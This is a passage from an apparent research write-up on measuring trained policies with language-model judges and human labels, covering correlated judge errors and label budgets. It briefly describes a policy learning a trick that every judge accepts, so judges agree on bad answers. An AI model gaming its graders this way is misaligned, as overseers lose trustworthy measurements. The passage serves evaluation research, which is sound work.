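This requires the labellers' errors to be independent after the method accounts for the true label and for features of the text, such as how hard it is to classify. Language-model judges probably violate this assumption. In Kohli's study, nine of them provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A policy that learns a trick accepted by every judge makes their errors more alike. The judges would then agree on the bad answers, and that agreement would raise the method's estimate of their accuracy.

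### A budget for human labels

The number of human labels needed depends on what the researcher wants to detect. Estimating the difference between two policies to within 5 points takes roughly 740 human labels per policy if about 60% of each policy's answers are good. A judge that makes each label twice as informative reduces this to 370. If one of the policies has learned to exploit the judge, the judge will probably save far fewer labels for that policy.

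Even without a judge's help, the comparison needs about 1,500 human labels. At a dollar each, they cost a tenth of the $15,000 assumed for one training run. Expert labels at ten dollars each would cost as much as the run.

Measuring twelve checkpoints of one run to the same precision would take almost 9,000 human labels. It makes more sense to trace the whole curve with the gold-standard judge and collect human labels only for the few checkpoints that decide the comparison.

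Detecting large failures takes far fewer labels. If the gold-standard judge accepts 90% of a policy's answers but people would accept fewer than half, labelling 30 randomly chosen answers will almost always reveal the difference.
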